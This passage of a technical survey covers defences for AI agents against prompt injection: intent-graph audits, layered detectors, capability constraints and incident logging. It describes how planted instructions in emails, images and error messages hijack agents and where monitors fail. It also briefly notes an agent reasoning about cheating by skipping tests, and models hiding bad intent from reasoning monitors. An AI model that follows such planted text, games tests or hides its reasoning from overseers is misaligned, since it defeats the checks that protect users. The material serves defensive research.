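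Foerster and colleagues left out CaMeL's policies because they are hard to apply to clicks. Code can check the account number in a payment call, but a click at the same position could log the user in or delete a file, depending on what is on the screen. This is a strong reason to give the office assistant a payment tool with explicit arguments instead of letting it operate the bank's website.

### An audit based on intent graphs

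While CaMeL replaces the usual agent loop, Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, keeps the loop and checks each call against a plan. Before the agent reads anything, a language model produces an intent graph from the user's request and the full list of tools. Each node is a step with the tools it may use and any limits on their arguments, and the connections show which steps must come first. Ordinary code then checks each call against the graph in about six microseconds.

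The code blocks a call if its tool isn't in the plan or an earlier step is missing. It flags a call if an argument is outside the limits or the call reuses values from a recently rejected call. Another check blocks calls that would unlock administrative powers, but it never stopped an attack in the tests.

Shavit tested the audit on AgentDojo, using published logs of an agent built on a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. The logs cover 97 user tasks in office work, team chat, travel and banking. They include one run of each task without an attack and 629 runs with planted instructions. Shavit used 21 tasks for development and reported the main results on the other 76. Shavit counted an attack as successful if it had worked on the undefended agent and the audit would not have flagged its first malicious call. The results are averages over three separately generated graphs per task. In the table,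 flagged tasks include blocked ones.

| Checks applied | Attack success | Attack success at the harmful step | Harmless tasks flagged | Harmless tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 45.7% | – | – |
| Tool allowlist | 10.2% | 9.6% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Allowlist and argument limits | 5.5% | 4.3% | 32.9% | 16.2% |
| Allowlist and order of steps | 8.1% | 7.3% | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| Full audit | 3.3% | 2.0% | 40.4% | 31.1% |
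| Allowlist and argument limits, local reading exempt | 13.4% | 4.3% | 25.4% | 8.8% |

The full audit reduced attack success from 45.7% to 3.3% (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0%) but flagged 40% of harmless tasks. The allowlist alone accounts for about five-sixths of the reduction. Most of these attacks needed a tool unrelated to the user's request, such as an email tool when the user had only asked who was invited to an event. Enforcing the order of steps was the least worthwhile check. When Shavit added it to the allowlist and argument limits, attack success fell by another 2.2 percentage points, but the share of harmless tasks blocked nearly doubled.

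Many false alarms came from calls that only looked something up, so Shavit exempted tools that read the user's own mail, files, calendar and similar data. The audit then missed more first malicious calls, because attacks often begin with a search, but it caught the harmful step just as often. Exempting the tool that fetches web pages was a mistake, because a web address can carry data out. With the full audit, this exemption raised attack success at the harmful step from 2.0% to 5.8%.

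Shavit also had a reasoning model review the remaining flagged calls. Its input included the request, the plan and the earlier calls, but no tool results, so injected text could reach it only through a call's arguments. In the version with an allowlist, argument limits and an exemption for reading, the model cleared a quarter of the harmless calls and none of the 226 harmful ones. This reduced the share of harmless tasks that were flagged from 27.6% to 21.1%. Each review took about 3.6 seconds.

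These figures come from replayed logs, so they don't show what an agent would have done after a refusal. It might have found another route to the attacker's goal, or another way to finish the user's task. Shavit also didn't test attackers who knew about the audit. A live trial with a newer model, GPT-5.2, was inconclusive because the undefended agent followed the planted instruction in none of 20 runs. The sample is small, but it suggests that the 45.7% applies to older agents that are easier to mislead.

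The forged supplier email would probably pass this audit. The employee's request to pay whatever is due justifies a payment step but doesn't specify the account, and the instructions for building the graph leave such values unrestricted. In Shavit's tests, 61% of steps had no argument limits. The reviewing model could not catch the forgery either, because it can't see where the account number came from.

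### How constraints fail

Ji and colleagues examined the logs of successful attacks on a range of defences and found six causes, two of which involve overly broad permissions. Some systems selected tools by their apparent function, and so admitted a malicious tool that resembled the right one. Others, including IsolateGPT in the refund case, controlled which tools ran but not the values passed to them.

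A third cause was untrusted text that reached the planning model indirectly. In one CaMeL test, the program tried to convert a restaurant review into a number and failed. The error message quoted the review, including the attacker's instruction, and the interpreter returned that message to the planning model so it could correct the program. The corrected program included the attacker's hotel booking. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) credits CaMeL with provable protection against injected instructions. This test shows that such a proof holds for a running system only if its software keeps all untrusted text from the planning model.

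The fourth cause was poor judgement by models that check other models. One such checker allowed the creation of a new account on the grounds that it might somehow help with a request to compare investments. The fifth was gaps in the policies. When a user asked an agent to pay a bill stored in a file, a language model wrote a policy that specified which file the agent could read but not whom it could pay. Text in the bill could therefore determine the recipient. The sixth cause, training that did not carry over to new kinds of attack, affects defences built into the model and not external constraints.

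To test the first two causes, Ji and colleagues rewrote attacks so that they used tools the user's task already needed. This roughly doubled the success rate against CaMeL, from 0.95% to 1.90%, and nearly tripled it against a filter that selects tools for each task, from 1.05% to 3.06%. The rates stayed low, but the researchers had done little to tune the attacks.

Qu and colleagues identify two problems that constraints on tool calls do not address. One is biased judgement. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to recommend a supplier, and one supplier's brochure contains flattering but irrelevant claims. The assistant may choose that supplier without making a single forbidden call. Qu and colleagues define the missing property as

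J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

where *q* is the request, *d* the material the agent must read, δ any added text that should make no difference to the answer, and *J* the agent's decision. None of the defences they reviewed guarantees this.

The other problem is untrustworthy tools. Checking the arguments to a payment tool is useful only if the tool works as described. Qu and colleagues cite a campaign that placed more than 1,000 malicious add-ons in the public collection for the agent system OpenClaw, and an audit of 42,447 add-ons, 26.1% of which had at least one vulnerability. Restricting the tool itself, for example by running it in a sandbox without access to other files, can limit some of the damage from such add-ons.

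### The cost in useful work

People often object that tight limits make agents useless. Ji and colleagues measured the loss of usefulness by running a GPT-4o agent on AgentDojo's 97 tasks without attacks. The table compares the agent's performance on these tasks with attack success across their test sets. Progent is a system that enforces rules, written by a person or a language model, about tools and their arguments.

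| Defence | Attack success | Harmless tasks completed | Time compared with no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | 80.4% | 1.0× |
| Tool filter | 4.6% | 70.1% | 0.9× |
| IsolateGPT | 0.1% | 37.1% | 2.7× |
| CaMeL | 4.8% | 59.8% | 3.5× |
| Progent, handwritten rules | 0.0% | 72.2% | 0.8× |
| Progent, rules written by a model | 4.6% | 77.3% | 3.3× |

The objection is justified for IsolateGPT, which completed fewer than half as many tasks as the undefended agent. CaMeL completed 72.5% of office tasks, close to the undefended agent's 75%, but only 25% of travel tasks, compared with the undefended agent's 70%. Ji and colleagues attribute CaMeL's losses to its fixed plan, which the agent can't adapt to what it finds. Progent's handwritten rules stopped every attack and reduced task completion by about eight percentage points, but the people who wrote them knew in detail what the tests involved.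 A company would have to write and maintain such rules for its own tools.

Confirmation by a person has a different drawback, approval fatigue: people who have approved thousands of harmless requests are likely to stop reading them. If employees give their assistants 200 tasks a day and the harness asks for confirmation on 40% of them, the share that Shavit's full audit flagged, they will see 80 requests a day. If there is one attack every 50 days, about 4,000 requests will be false alarms for each real one. Neither Shavit nor Ji and colleagues tested human reviewers, so their results don't show how much protection remains once people stop reading the requests. It is more practical to ask rarely and for a specific reason, for example when a supplier's account differs from the one on record.

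Supporters of tight limits reply that an agent needs few permissions at any one time, so the harness can grant them for each task. The tool filter does this by having a model choose the relevant tools before the agent starts. Evidence is mixed on whether the filter reduces the number of harmless tasks the agent completes. In the AgentDojo logs that Shavit analysed, the agent completed 69.7% of them with the filter and 67.1% without it. Ji and colleagues, using a later version of the same model, found a drop from 80.4% without the filter to 70.1% with it. Model-written rules in Progent lowered completion by only three points, but that is three of 97 tasks and could be chance.

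Permissions granted for a task can also be too narrow. In Shavit's tests, about 15% of harmless tasks needed a tool that the plan had left out, so a harness needs a way to add permissions during the task without letting the agent approve its own request. Permissions may also need to change when a user revises a request. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which the harness recorded which part of a request justified each permission. When the user revised that part, the harness withdrew only the permissions that depended on it. This made agents safer and more successful in tests with three models on two tasks.

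Granting permissions per task helps least when the task requires a dangerous permission. An assistant that pays invoices must be able to send money, so its safety depends on the checks on the account and the amount, and on the person who confirms exceptions. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes David C's advice that a task may not be a good use for a language model if the company can't tolerate the remaining risk.

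## What combining the layers achieves, and when it fails

The case for combining detection, constraints and logging consists of three premises and a conclusion:

- Every layer fails on some inputs.
- Attackers will find some of those inputs, or accidents will produce them.
- The layers do not all fail on the same inputs.
- A combination therefore lets through less harm than any one of its layers would alone.

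Tests of single detectors and constraints leave little doubt that every layer fails in some cases. In *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*, Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025) explain why neither of the two main protections, restrictions enforced by ordinary software and the judgement of a language model, is enough alone. The restrictions lack the context that a versatile agent's work requires, and they can block useful actions. A language model can take context into account, but planted text can manipulate its judgement.

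### Whether attackers find the gaps

A public contest that Microsoft helped to organise tested this premise. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports that 839 participants made 461,640 attempts to mislead a simulated email assistant. An attempt succeeded if the assistant retrieved the participant's email, the defence did not flag it, and the assistant then sent a message with the required content to the required address. Participants knew which defence they faced and could try as often as they liked, but they could not see the assistant's replies.

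The organisers used four main defences. Spotlighting marks outside text with unusual characters and tells the model not to follow instructions in it. A text classifier looks for attacks in the wording. TaskTracker, a probe, compares a language model's activations before and after it reads the email. The fourth defence is a language model acting as a judge. One task was to make the assistant leak a profit forecast from another email. Of the teams that tried this against GPT-4o-mini, 60.0% beat the classifier, 52.9% beat spotlighting, 44.0% beat TaskTracker and 31.8% beat the judge. With all the defences switched on, 16.6% succeeded.

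Stronger detectors mainly made attackers work harder. Teams that eventually beat the classifier averaged 89 failed attempts, while those that beat the judge averaged 506. That many attempts would take a person a lot of work, but a program could make them easily.

The organisers then strengthened the defences and ran a second phase. In five weeks, nobody beat the full set of defences on GPT-4o-mini, so attackers do not always find a gap in the time they have. But SecurityWeek reports that adaptive attacks raised the success rate against the defences of Google's Gemini 2.0 in 16 of 24 cases. A low success rate can also be enough for an attacker if attacks are easy to produce. Abdelnabi and colleagues used a language model to write 500 new attacks based on techniques from the contest. Without any tuning, 10 of them worked on GPT-5.2 and 90 on the smaller GPT-5.4-mini.

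Accidents don't depend on anyone searching for a gap. If a company processes enough invoices, a clerk will eventually mistype an account number.

### An illustrative calculation

An attack succeeds only if the detector misses it and the constraints permit the harmful action. If *D* stands for a miss by the detector and *C* for a harmful action that the constraints permit, then

P(D and C) ≤ min(P(D), P(C))

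Adding a layer therefore can't increase the number of successful attacks, as long as it doesn't weaken the other layers. How much it reduces that number depends on how much the layers' failures overlap. If two layers fail on exactly the same inputs, the second adds nothing.

The figures in the following example are invented. The expected number of successes is

attempts × detector miss rate × share of missed attempts in which the constraints permit the harmful action

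Suppose attackers make 200 attempts a month and the agent follows every planted instruction that reaches it. If the detector misses 20% of the attempts and the constraints permit the harmful action in 10% of those, then 200 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 4 attempts succeed each month. But if the attacks that the detector misses also tend to use permitted actions, the constraints might permit the harmful action in 40% of them, and 16 attempts would succeed.

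Testing each layer separately might not reveal this difference, because in both rows of the table the detector misses 40 of the 200 attempts and the constraints allow 20.

| Relationship between failures | Detector flags, constraints permit | Detector misses, constraints refuse | Detector misses, constraints permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 16 | 36 | 4 |
| Overlapping | 4 | 24 | 16 |

With the same results for each layer separately, the number of successful attacks could be anything from 0 to 20. A company that multiplies the two failure rates assumes that the layers fail independently, and attackers have good reason to make that assumption false. The forged supplier email reads like normal business, so the detector may miss it. It also asks for a payment, which the assistant has to be allowed to make.

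Layers can also fail together less often than they would by chance. In the first phase of the contest, the assistant called its email tool in about 19% of the attempts that a detector flagged, but only 4% of those it did not flag. Abdelnabi and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between evading detection and controlling the assistant. Their comparison pools versions of the task with different defences, which may explain part of the gap.

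### What logging adds

Logging reduces losses from later attacks if someone reads the log, identifies the attacker's route and closes it, but it doesn't prevent the first successful attack. Suppose the four successful attacks all use the same route, and attempts are spread evenly over a 30-day month. If the team closes the route after 3 days, the expected number of successes falls from 4 to 4 × 3/30 = 0.4. In the overlapping case, it falls from 16 to 1.6.

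This calculation starts the three days at the first attempt. If the team learns of the route only from a loss, about 0.4 more losses will follow that one before the team closes the route. The team may be able to start earlier, because the log also records refused payments. In the independent case, the constraints refuse 36 attempts a month that the detector missed. Each refusal can lead an investigator to an email that should have raised an alarm. The saving disappears if the attacker makes every attempt on the first day or switches to a new route.

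### How much real detectors overlap

After the contest, Abdelnabi and colleagues reran their detectors on 25,323 emails from the first phase that had made the assistant call its email tool. They published miss rates for individual detectors and for combinations, counting an email as detected if any detector in the combination flagged it. The expected rate in the table is the product of the separate miss rates. The probes are two versions of TaskTracker that use different language models, Phi-3 and Phi-4.

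| Detectors | Miss rates alone | Expected if independent | Measured together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier and Phi-3 probe | 39.6%, 23.9% | 9.5% | 11.0% |
| Text classifier and Phi-4 probe | 39.6%, 11.9% | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| Phi-3 probe and Phi-4 probe | 23.9%, 11.9% | 2.8% | 7.3% |
| All three and the judge (0.6% alone) | as above | 0.007% | 0.2% |

The two probes use the same method and training data, and together they missed more than two and a half times as many attacks as they would have if their errors were independent. The text classifier is much weaker than the Phi-3 probe, but adding it to the Phi-4 probe helped almost as much as adding the Phi-3 probe did, presumably because it works differently. All four detectors together missed about 50 emails, but would have missed only about two if their errors were independent.

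In the same data, removing the judge raises the miss rate from 0.2% to 4.4%, while removing any one of the other three detectors leaves it at 0.2% or 0.3%. The ranking changed in the second phase, where the judge's miss rate was 3.5% and the Phi-4 probe's was only 0.2%. Keeping only the judge would therefore be risky, because a detector that seems redundant against one set of attacks can be the most useful one against the next.

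Meta's *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) combined two less similar detectors. Prompt Guard 2 is a small classifier, while AlignmentCheck uses a large language model to read the agent's reasoning and actions and look for departures from the user's request. The researchers tested both on stored AgentDojo runs from ten models, using a single style of attack.

| Detectors | Attack success | Harmless tasks completed |
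|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.7% |

If the detectors had failed independently, about 1.2% of attacks would have succeeded, so their failures overlapped only moderately. Using both made the agents complete about a tenth fewer tasks, mostly because of AlignmentCheck. Adding the classifier to AlignmentCheck cut successful attacks by another 40% and lowered task completion by less than half a percentage point. However, the scoring counted an attack as prevented if either detector flagged the run at any point, so an alarm raised after the harmful call would still count.

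LlamaFirewall also checks the code an agent writes, which helps catch insecure code even when there is no attack. In one of Meta's examples, an agent copies an insecure database query from a popular post by a well-meaning programmer. The post contains no prompt injection to detect, but the code check can still reject the query. In a manually labelled test, this check found 79% of insecure code, and 96% of its alerts were correct.

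### A test that assumes the agent is compromised

The contest and Meta's test did not include capability constraints. Fokou (2026) tested a system with these constraints in *PARALLAX*. Fixed rules check each tool call first. Pattern rules, a small classifier and a separate language model examine calls that the fixed rules don't settle, and a person decides a few of the remaining calls.

In preliminary tests with a working agent, all three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, refused every harmful request even without these checks, so the tests could not measure the checks' effect. Fokou therefore bypassed the model and sent 280 harmful tool calls directly to the checks. This method, which Fokou calls Assume-Compromise Evaluation, measures the protection that remains if an attacker fully controls the agent.

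In the default setting, the checks blocked 277 of the 280 harmful calls and none of the 50 harmless ones. The strictest setting blocked all 280, but also 18 of the harmless calls (36%). These results probably overstate the system's performance, because Fokou had added rules to close gaps found in earlier testing. With only 50 harmless calls tested, the true false-alarm rate in the default setting could still be almost 6%.

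The separate language model checked all three harmful calls that got through the default setting and classified them as safe. It receives only the proposed call, so an attacker can't influence it through the rest of the conversation, but it also can't check whether the user's task requires the call. One of the three calls sent data to a web address that looked like a validation service.

The system can also miss harm that is spread over several calls. For example, an agent can write a harmful script to a file and then run it. The system checks the request to write the file and the command to run it, but it doesn't analyse what the script will do.

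The fixed rules, pattern rules and classifier blocked 206 calls, the language model 73 and the simulated human reviewer one. These counts don't establish Fokou's conclusion that the system would remain safe without the language model and the reviewer, because processing stops at the first check that blocks a call and Fokou did not repeat the tests with the language model switched off. This matters because the system allows only 100 language-model checks a day by default, and an attacker could use them up with harmless-looking calls.

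Some newer work tests the parts of a defence separately. *Agentic AI Defense* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, 2026) studied instructions hidden in the image data of a logo in an email signature. Its defence attaches an "untrusted" label to the output of any tool that decodes hidden content, and signs the label cryptographically. It also records where the information goes and checks this history before a sensitive call. The history is needed as well as the label because a compromised agent could present a genuine label from unrelated, trusted data, and the separate record would reveal the substitution.

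However, these are all parts of one constraint. None of these studies takes one working agent and removes the detector, the constraints and the log one at a time, so the benefit of the full three-layer design is still unmeasured.

### Shared causes of failure

Layers fail together when they depend on the same component, such as one model that both reads the email and approves the payment. To avoid this, Fokou's system uses a different model for the review and requires it to repeat a random string in its answer. If the string is missing, the system treats the reviewer as hijacked by the content under review and blocks the call. This catches crude attacks, but a reviewer misled by an email can still repeat the string.

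A harness that enforces everything is another shared component. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) put pattern scanning, policy checks and a signed log in a single gateway between the agent and its tools. The gateway blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls. It receives calls through modified versions of the software libraries that agents use, so a call made without those libraries avoids the scan, the policy check and the log. Fokou's system also runs all its checks in one trusted process, and Fokou acknowledges that the entire security model fails if an attacker compromises that process.

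A stolen credential can also bypass all three layers. A thief who has the office assistant's login for the payment service can make payments without forging an email or using an agent. The detector has nothing to scan, the harness never handles the payment, and its log contains no entry. The only remaining safeguards are the payment service's own, such as a daily limit and an account statement. The company should therefore keep at least one constraint and one record outside the harness.

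Some attacks may get past every layer. Chu found no benchmark that tests attacks whose effects build up over several sessions. For example, a forged email might lead the assistant to save a false account number in its memory. A month later, the detector has no suspicious email to examine, and if the harness treats that memory as company data, a check on the number's origin may pass.

### Google's mix of fixed rules and model-based checks

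*Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz and Olive, 2025) proposes combining fixed controls with defences that use a model's judgement. Its three principles are that agents need clearly identified human controllers, limited powers and observable actions. The limits should change with the task, so that an agent helping with creative writing cannot delete files. The log should include inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs and, ideally, intermediate reasoning. The abstract calls this an "aspirational framework", so Google's existing agents may not all follow it.

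Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, describes the defences in the company's office products more concretely. A central policy engine applies the fixed defences, which include user confirmation, removal of dangerous web addresses, and rules on which tools an agent may use in sequence. The model-based defences include trained classifiers, and language models instructed to recognise attacks. Google also trains Gemini itself to ignore planted instructions.

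These defences take different amounts of time to update. When Google learns of a new attack, staff can quickly add a fixed rule that blocks it. Meanwhile, the company generates variations of the attack, uses some to retrain the classifiers and keeps others for testing. It then runs simulated attacks on products such as Gmail and Docs with and without the updated defence. This comparison can show what each update contributes, but Gavish reports no attack success rates. The central engine makes rapid changes possible, but it also means a mistaken rule could affect several products at once.

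### Whether detection is worth having once actions are contained

Yocam and colleagues argue that defenders should "contain, do not detect". A detector has to recognise every present and future way of hiding an instruction. Containment treats all decoded content as untrusted, so the attacker's wording makes no difference. In their tests, a keyword scanner and a simple parser each missed 62.5% of attacks, while their own defence stopped every attack. Google engineers Shubham Saboo and Eric Dong also emphasise containment. Quoted in Help Net Security's *Google's $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust*, they recommend leaving reasoning to the model and enforcing strict limits in the infrastructure around it.

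Containment can also block legitimate work that depends on outside content. The defence built by Yocam and colleagues initially let agents complete only 67% of legitimate tasks. Adding an audited procedure for promoting content to trusted status raised this to 100%. But a person or system must decide what to promote, and that decision may again depend on judging the content. Containment also relies on a complete list of decoding tools. If a tool is missing from the list, the content it extracts may not be labelled untrusted.

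Detection can also reduce misuse of actions that the constraints must allow. In the illustrative calculation, 20 attacks a month succeed without a detector. Adding one prevents 16 of them if the layers fail independently, but only 4 if their failures overlap. Both sides of the dispute can be right about different agents. A detector adds little to an agent that can only read public documents and write a summary for its user. For an agent that pays invoices, preventing even four thefts a month could easily justify the detector's cost, and investigators can also use its alerts to find the relevant log entries.

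### What extra layers cost

Extra layers can create false confidence. A company that installs a detector and then relaxes its constraints may lose the benefit. In the illustrative calculation, the detector reduces successful attacks from 20 to 4 when failures are independent. If the constraints then permit 50% of harmful actions instead of 10%, the number returns to 20. Perfect scores on small test sets, such as AEGIS's 48 attacks, encourage this mistake.

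False alarms add up across layers, as they do across the stages of a detector. Three checks that each wrongly block 2% of harmless calls would together block almost 6% if their errors were independent. Fokou warns that users who are interrupted too often may switch the protection off, as they did with overly aggressive antivirus software.

The delay depends more on the type of check than on the number of layers. AEGIS added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. In Fokou's system, the fixed rules took less than a millisecond, but the classifier and the language model each took about two seconds. Fokou attributes most of the classifier's delay to a slow software connection and expects to shorten that delay.

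Complexity is harder to measure. Each layer adds code that can contain errors, and AEGIS has to work with 14 agent frameworks, any of which may change. These risks are a good reason not to add untested layers, but a weak reason to leave out a simple check of the payment account, which can stop fraud that a detector has missed. A new layer is worth adding if it stops harm that the existing ones let through, and only testing them together can establish that.

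### Testing a design by assuming each layer lost

A team can test the office assistant by disabling one layer at a time and repeating the same attacks and harmless tasks. The team should use a copy of the system with a dummy bank, because some of the payments will go through.

| Assumed loss | How to simulate it | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | Pass every email to the agent | Which harmful payments the constraints permit |
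| Constraints | Let the payment tool accept any account and amount | Which attacks the detector misses |
| Log | Stop the harness from writing entries | Whether payments continue and how soon anyone notices |
| Agent's model | Send harmful calls directly to the harness | Which calls the constraints refuse |
| Harness or credential | Call the payment service directly with the assistant's login | Which limits and records remain |

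In the illustrative calculation, losing the detector raises successful attacks to 20 a month, and losing the constraints raises them to 40. If the company couldn't tolerate 20 thefts, it would need tighter constraints, however well the detector performs. Losing the log doesn't change how many attacks succeed at first, but an attacker may be able to keep using the same route for the whole month. The company should therefore decide in advance whether the assistant may keep making payments when logging stops.

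For each attempt, the team should record the result from every layer, even if an earlier one would have blocked it. Otherwise it will know how often each layer fails, but not how often they fail on the same attempt. The attempts should include accidents, such as a mistyped account number, and attacks by people who know which layers remain. The team also needs enough attempts, because even if 150 attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be about 2%.

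## What a complete record of each step contains

### The questions an investigator has to answer

Suppose the office assistant has paid £8,400 to the forged account and the real supplier has complained. An investigator needs to know what the model received, what it proposed, which checks allowed the payment and why, what the harness then ran, and what changed as a result. A log of tool names and times would contain only this:

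```
14:03:07  read_email
14:03:09  find_invoice
14:03:12  send_payment
```

These lines fit a fraud, a mistyped digit and an ordinary payment equally well. They leave out the email's text, the account number and the name of anyone who approved the payment. The last line doesn't show whether the bank accepted the payment.

*Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case of the same kind. A coding agent summarises problem reports from a public website, follows instructions hidden in one of them and sends the developer's cloud credentials to an attacker. Nobody notices for days, because the log contains only normal-looking tool calls and doesn't link the outgoing request to the step that read the credentials.

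*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) starts from the possible causes of an incident and works out what information would test each one. It distinguishes system factors (such as training or faults in the harness), contextual factors (the task, the tools and outside information) and cognitive errors, which are observable mistakes in how an agent handles information or chooses an action. In the supplier fraud, the missing account check would be a system factor, the forged email a contextual factor, and the agent's failure to compare the new account with the one on record a cognitive error. Each cause needs a different repair. To identify the causes, investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system and its recent changes, and information about the tools.

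Public reports seldom contain this information. Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let hidden instructions in an email extract confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it, but the public advisories don't explain why Copilot complied. It may have misidentified the instructions as the user's, or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. Without the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's output, outsiders can't tell which happened or judge whether the fix was adequate.

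### What each entry should contain

At each step, the harness should store the frame and a record of what the detector, the constraints, any human approver and the tool did. The table shows an example entry for the forged payment, with invented values. In this version, someone in finance had also believed the email and added the new account to the approved list.

| Part of the entry | Content for the supplier payment |
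|---|---|
| Assembled input | Instructions, user's request, tool descriptions, email and invoice result, exactly as sent to the model |
| Versions and settings | Exact versions of the model, harness and tools; settings that control randomness |
| Proposed call | Pay £8,400 to the new account for this invoice |
| Detector result | Score 0.42, threshold 0.80, detector version |
| Policy decision | Allowed under version 12 of the rules and the 09:40 version of the approved list |
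| Human approval | Approver's name, the time and the exact message shown |
| Executed call | The request that the harness sent to the bank |
| Result | The bank's response and the account balance before and after |
| Origins | Account number from this email; amount from the invoice database |

The version of the approved list matters because finance will correct the list once it discovers the fraud. An investigator who looked only at the corrected list would conclude that the account check had failed, when it had worked as written on bad data.

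Model versions matter for a similar reason. Ezell and colleagues describe an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected that several changes, each beneficial-looking alone, had combined to cause this. An entry that recorded only "GPT-4o" would not show whether an incident happened before or after such an update.

The record needs separate fields for the call the model proposed and the call the harness executed, because the harness can change or repeat a call. If the model proposed one payment and the bank received two, the duplicate came from the harness. The record also needs the exact approval message, to show whether the approver could have noticed a change to the payee's account.

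*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what reports of attacks on agents should contain. It recommends recording whose identity the agent used for each tool call, since an agent may act with a user's permissions or with its own. It also recommends recording all the tools and freedom of action the agent had, including any it did not use. The unused permissions help an investigator judge how much worse the incident could have been.

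### Two published formats

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (*Agent Flight Recorder*, 2026) built a recorder that stores eight fields for each action. Chen and colleagues published a sample log entry for a single tool call. They describe the entry as illustrative and not ready for deployment.

| Field | Bindschaedler and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Proposed tool and arguments | Tool, arguments and step in the plan |
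| Policy evaluation | Checks, verdicts and policy version | Policy name, decision and version |
| Human approval | Approver, message shown and time | None |
| Execution | Exact call as run | No separate field |
| Effects | Returned value, change or error | Status, size and hash of the output |
| Context provenance | Sources with hashes; test or live environment | Trust labels on inputs and outputs |
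| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent, tool software and add-ons | Model and agent versions |
| Delegation provenance | Requesting agent and the authority it passed on | User and session, but no requesting agent |

A hash is a short value computed from data. Anyone with a copy of the data can check it against the hash, but nobody can recover the data from the hash alone. In the sample entry, the tool reads a file and the log keeps only a hash of its contents. Chen and colleagues chose this to limit the private data in the log. If the office assistant's log also kept only hashes of emails, and the forged email later disappeared from the mailbox, the investigator could no longer read it.

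The sample entry has one useful field that the recorder lacks, the remaining lifetime of the permission behind the call. Neither format has a field for the model's complete input. The recorder can show that an email was among the sources, but not whether the model received the full text or a summary. A company that wants full frame logging would have to add the assembled input to whichever format it uses.

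### Whether to log the model's reasoning

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they call a tool. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend saving all of it. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because it varies between providers and versions, it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and contracts may forbid logging it. They instead record the action the model proposed.

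Ezell and colleagues consider reasoning one of the few kinds of information that are relevant to all three groups of causes. They cite an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent's plan to cheat by skipping tests was evident from its reasoning. But they warn that written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced the action. Research they cite found that training a model not to express bad intentions in its reasoning can lead it to hide the behaviour instead.

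The disagreement is partly about what the reasoning is for. It is weak proof of why the agent acted, but it can save investigators a lot of time by showing them where to look. If the assistant wrote that the supplier had changed banks, the investigator would know to look for an email about bank details. The investigator could then connect that email to the payment call by comparing the account numbers in the two, without relying on the model's explanation.

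A company should log the model's reasoning where its contract allows. If the harness puts earlier reasoning into the next prompt, that reasoning is also part of the model's input, and the record of that step is incomplete without it. Some providers may return only a summary or nothing. The record should state whether it contains the full reasoning, a summary or none, so that nobody later mistakes a summary for the full text.

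### Why the log needs the exact input

A log that keeps only the original files can be misleading. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (Trail of Bits, August 2025) describes an attack in which researchers at the security firm gave a harmless-looking image to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. The software around the model shrank the image before the model received it. Shrinking computes each new pixel from several old ones, and the researchers had prepared the image so that written instructions became visible only in the smaller copy. The agent then sent data from the user's Google Calendar to an outside email address. Nobody had to confirm this, because the default configuration of the connected tools approved every call.

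If the log had contained only the original image, an investigator would have found nothing suspicious in it and probably ruled it out as the cause. The user would have known no more than the investigator. Vertex AI Studio, another Google product where the attack worked, showed users the full-size image instead of the one the model received.

Shrinking the original image again during the investigation might not reproduce the text, because software libraries implement the same resizing method differently. Storing the smaller image avoids this problem. The original is also worth keeping because it is the file the attacker sent.

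Sometimes the model's provider resizes the image, so the harness never has the smaller copy. Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking images, which also keeps the logged image the same as the model's. If shrinking is unavoidable, it recommends showing the user a preview of what the model will receive.

### Where to record

No single recording point captures a complete entry.

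| Recording point | Captures | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Model's input and output, detector results, policy decisions, approvals | What a tool does internally; actions outside the harness; changes the provider makes to the input |
| Proxy between agent and tools | Tool calls, arguments and responses | The full prompt and reasoning; tools that don't use the proxy |
| Operating system | Files opened, programs run, network connections | The reason for an action; effects on other computers |
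| Tool provider | Every action taken with a credential, including a stolen one | What the agent read beforehand |

The harness is the most useful starting point, but a proxy is easier to add to an existing agent. *ChainWatch*, for example, is a design for a proxy that observes calls without changing the model, the application or the tool servers. Both a harness and a proxy can miss actions that bypass them, as Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge of their recorder.

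When an agent runs a script, the harness may log only the command, while the operating system can record which files the script deleted. Operating system records can be hard to interpret, however. Pustozerova and colleagues give the example of a click on a region of a web page, which means little until someone establishes that the region contained an "approve" button.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests that the company running an agent and the provider of a tool should both keep logs. The company's log shows more about the agent's overall behaviour, and the provider's shows more about what the tool did. For the office assistant, this means keeping the bank's records as well as the harness's.

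An investigator combining records from several computers needs an identifier that the records share, because the computers' clocks may disagree. According to the AI Alliance, an industry group, the July 2026 release of MCP standardises how systems pass these identifiers to each other.

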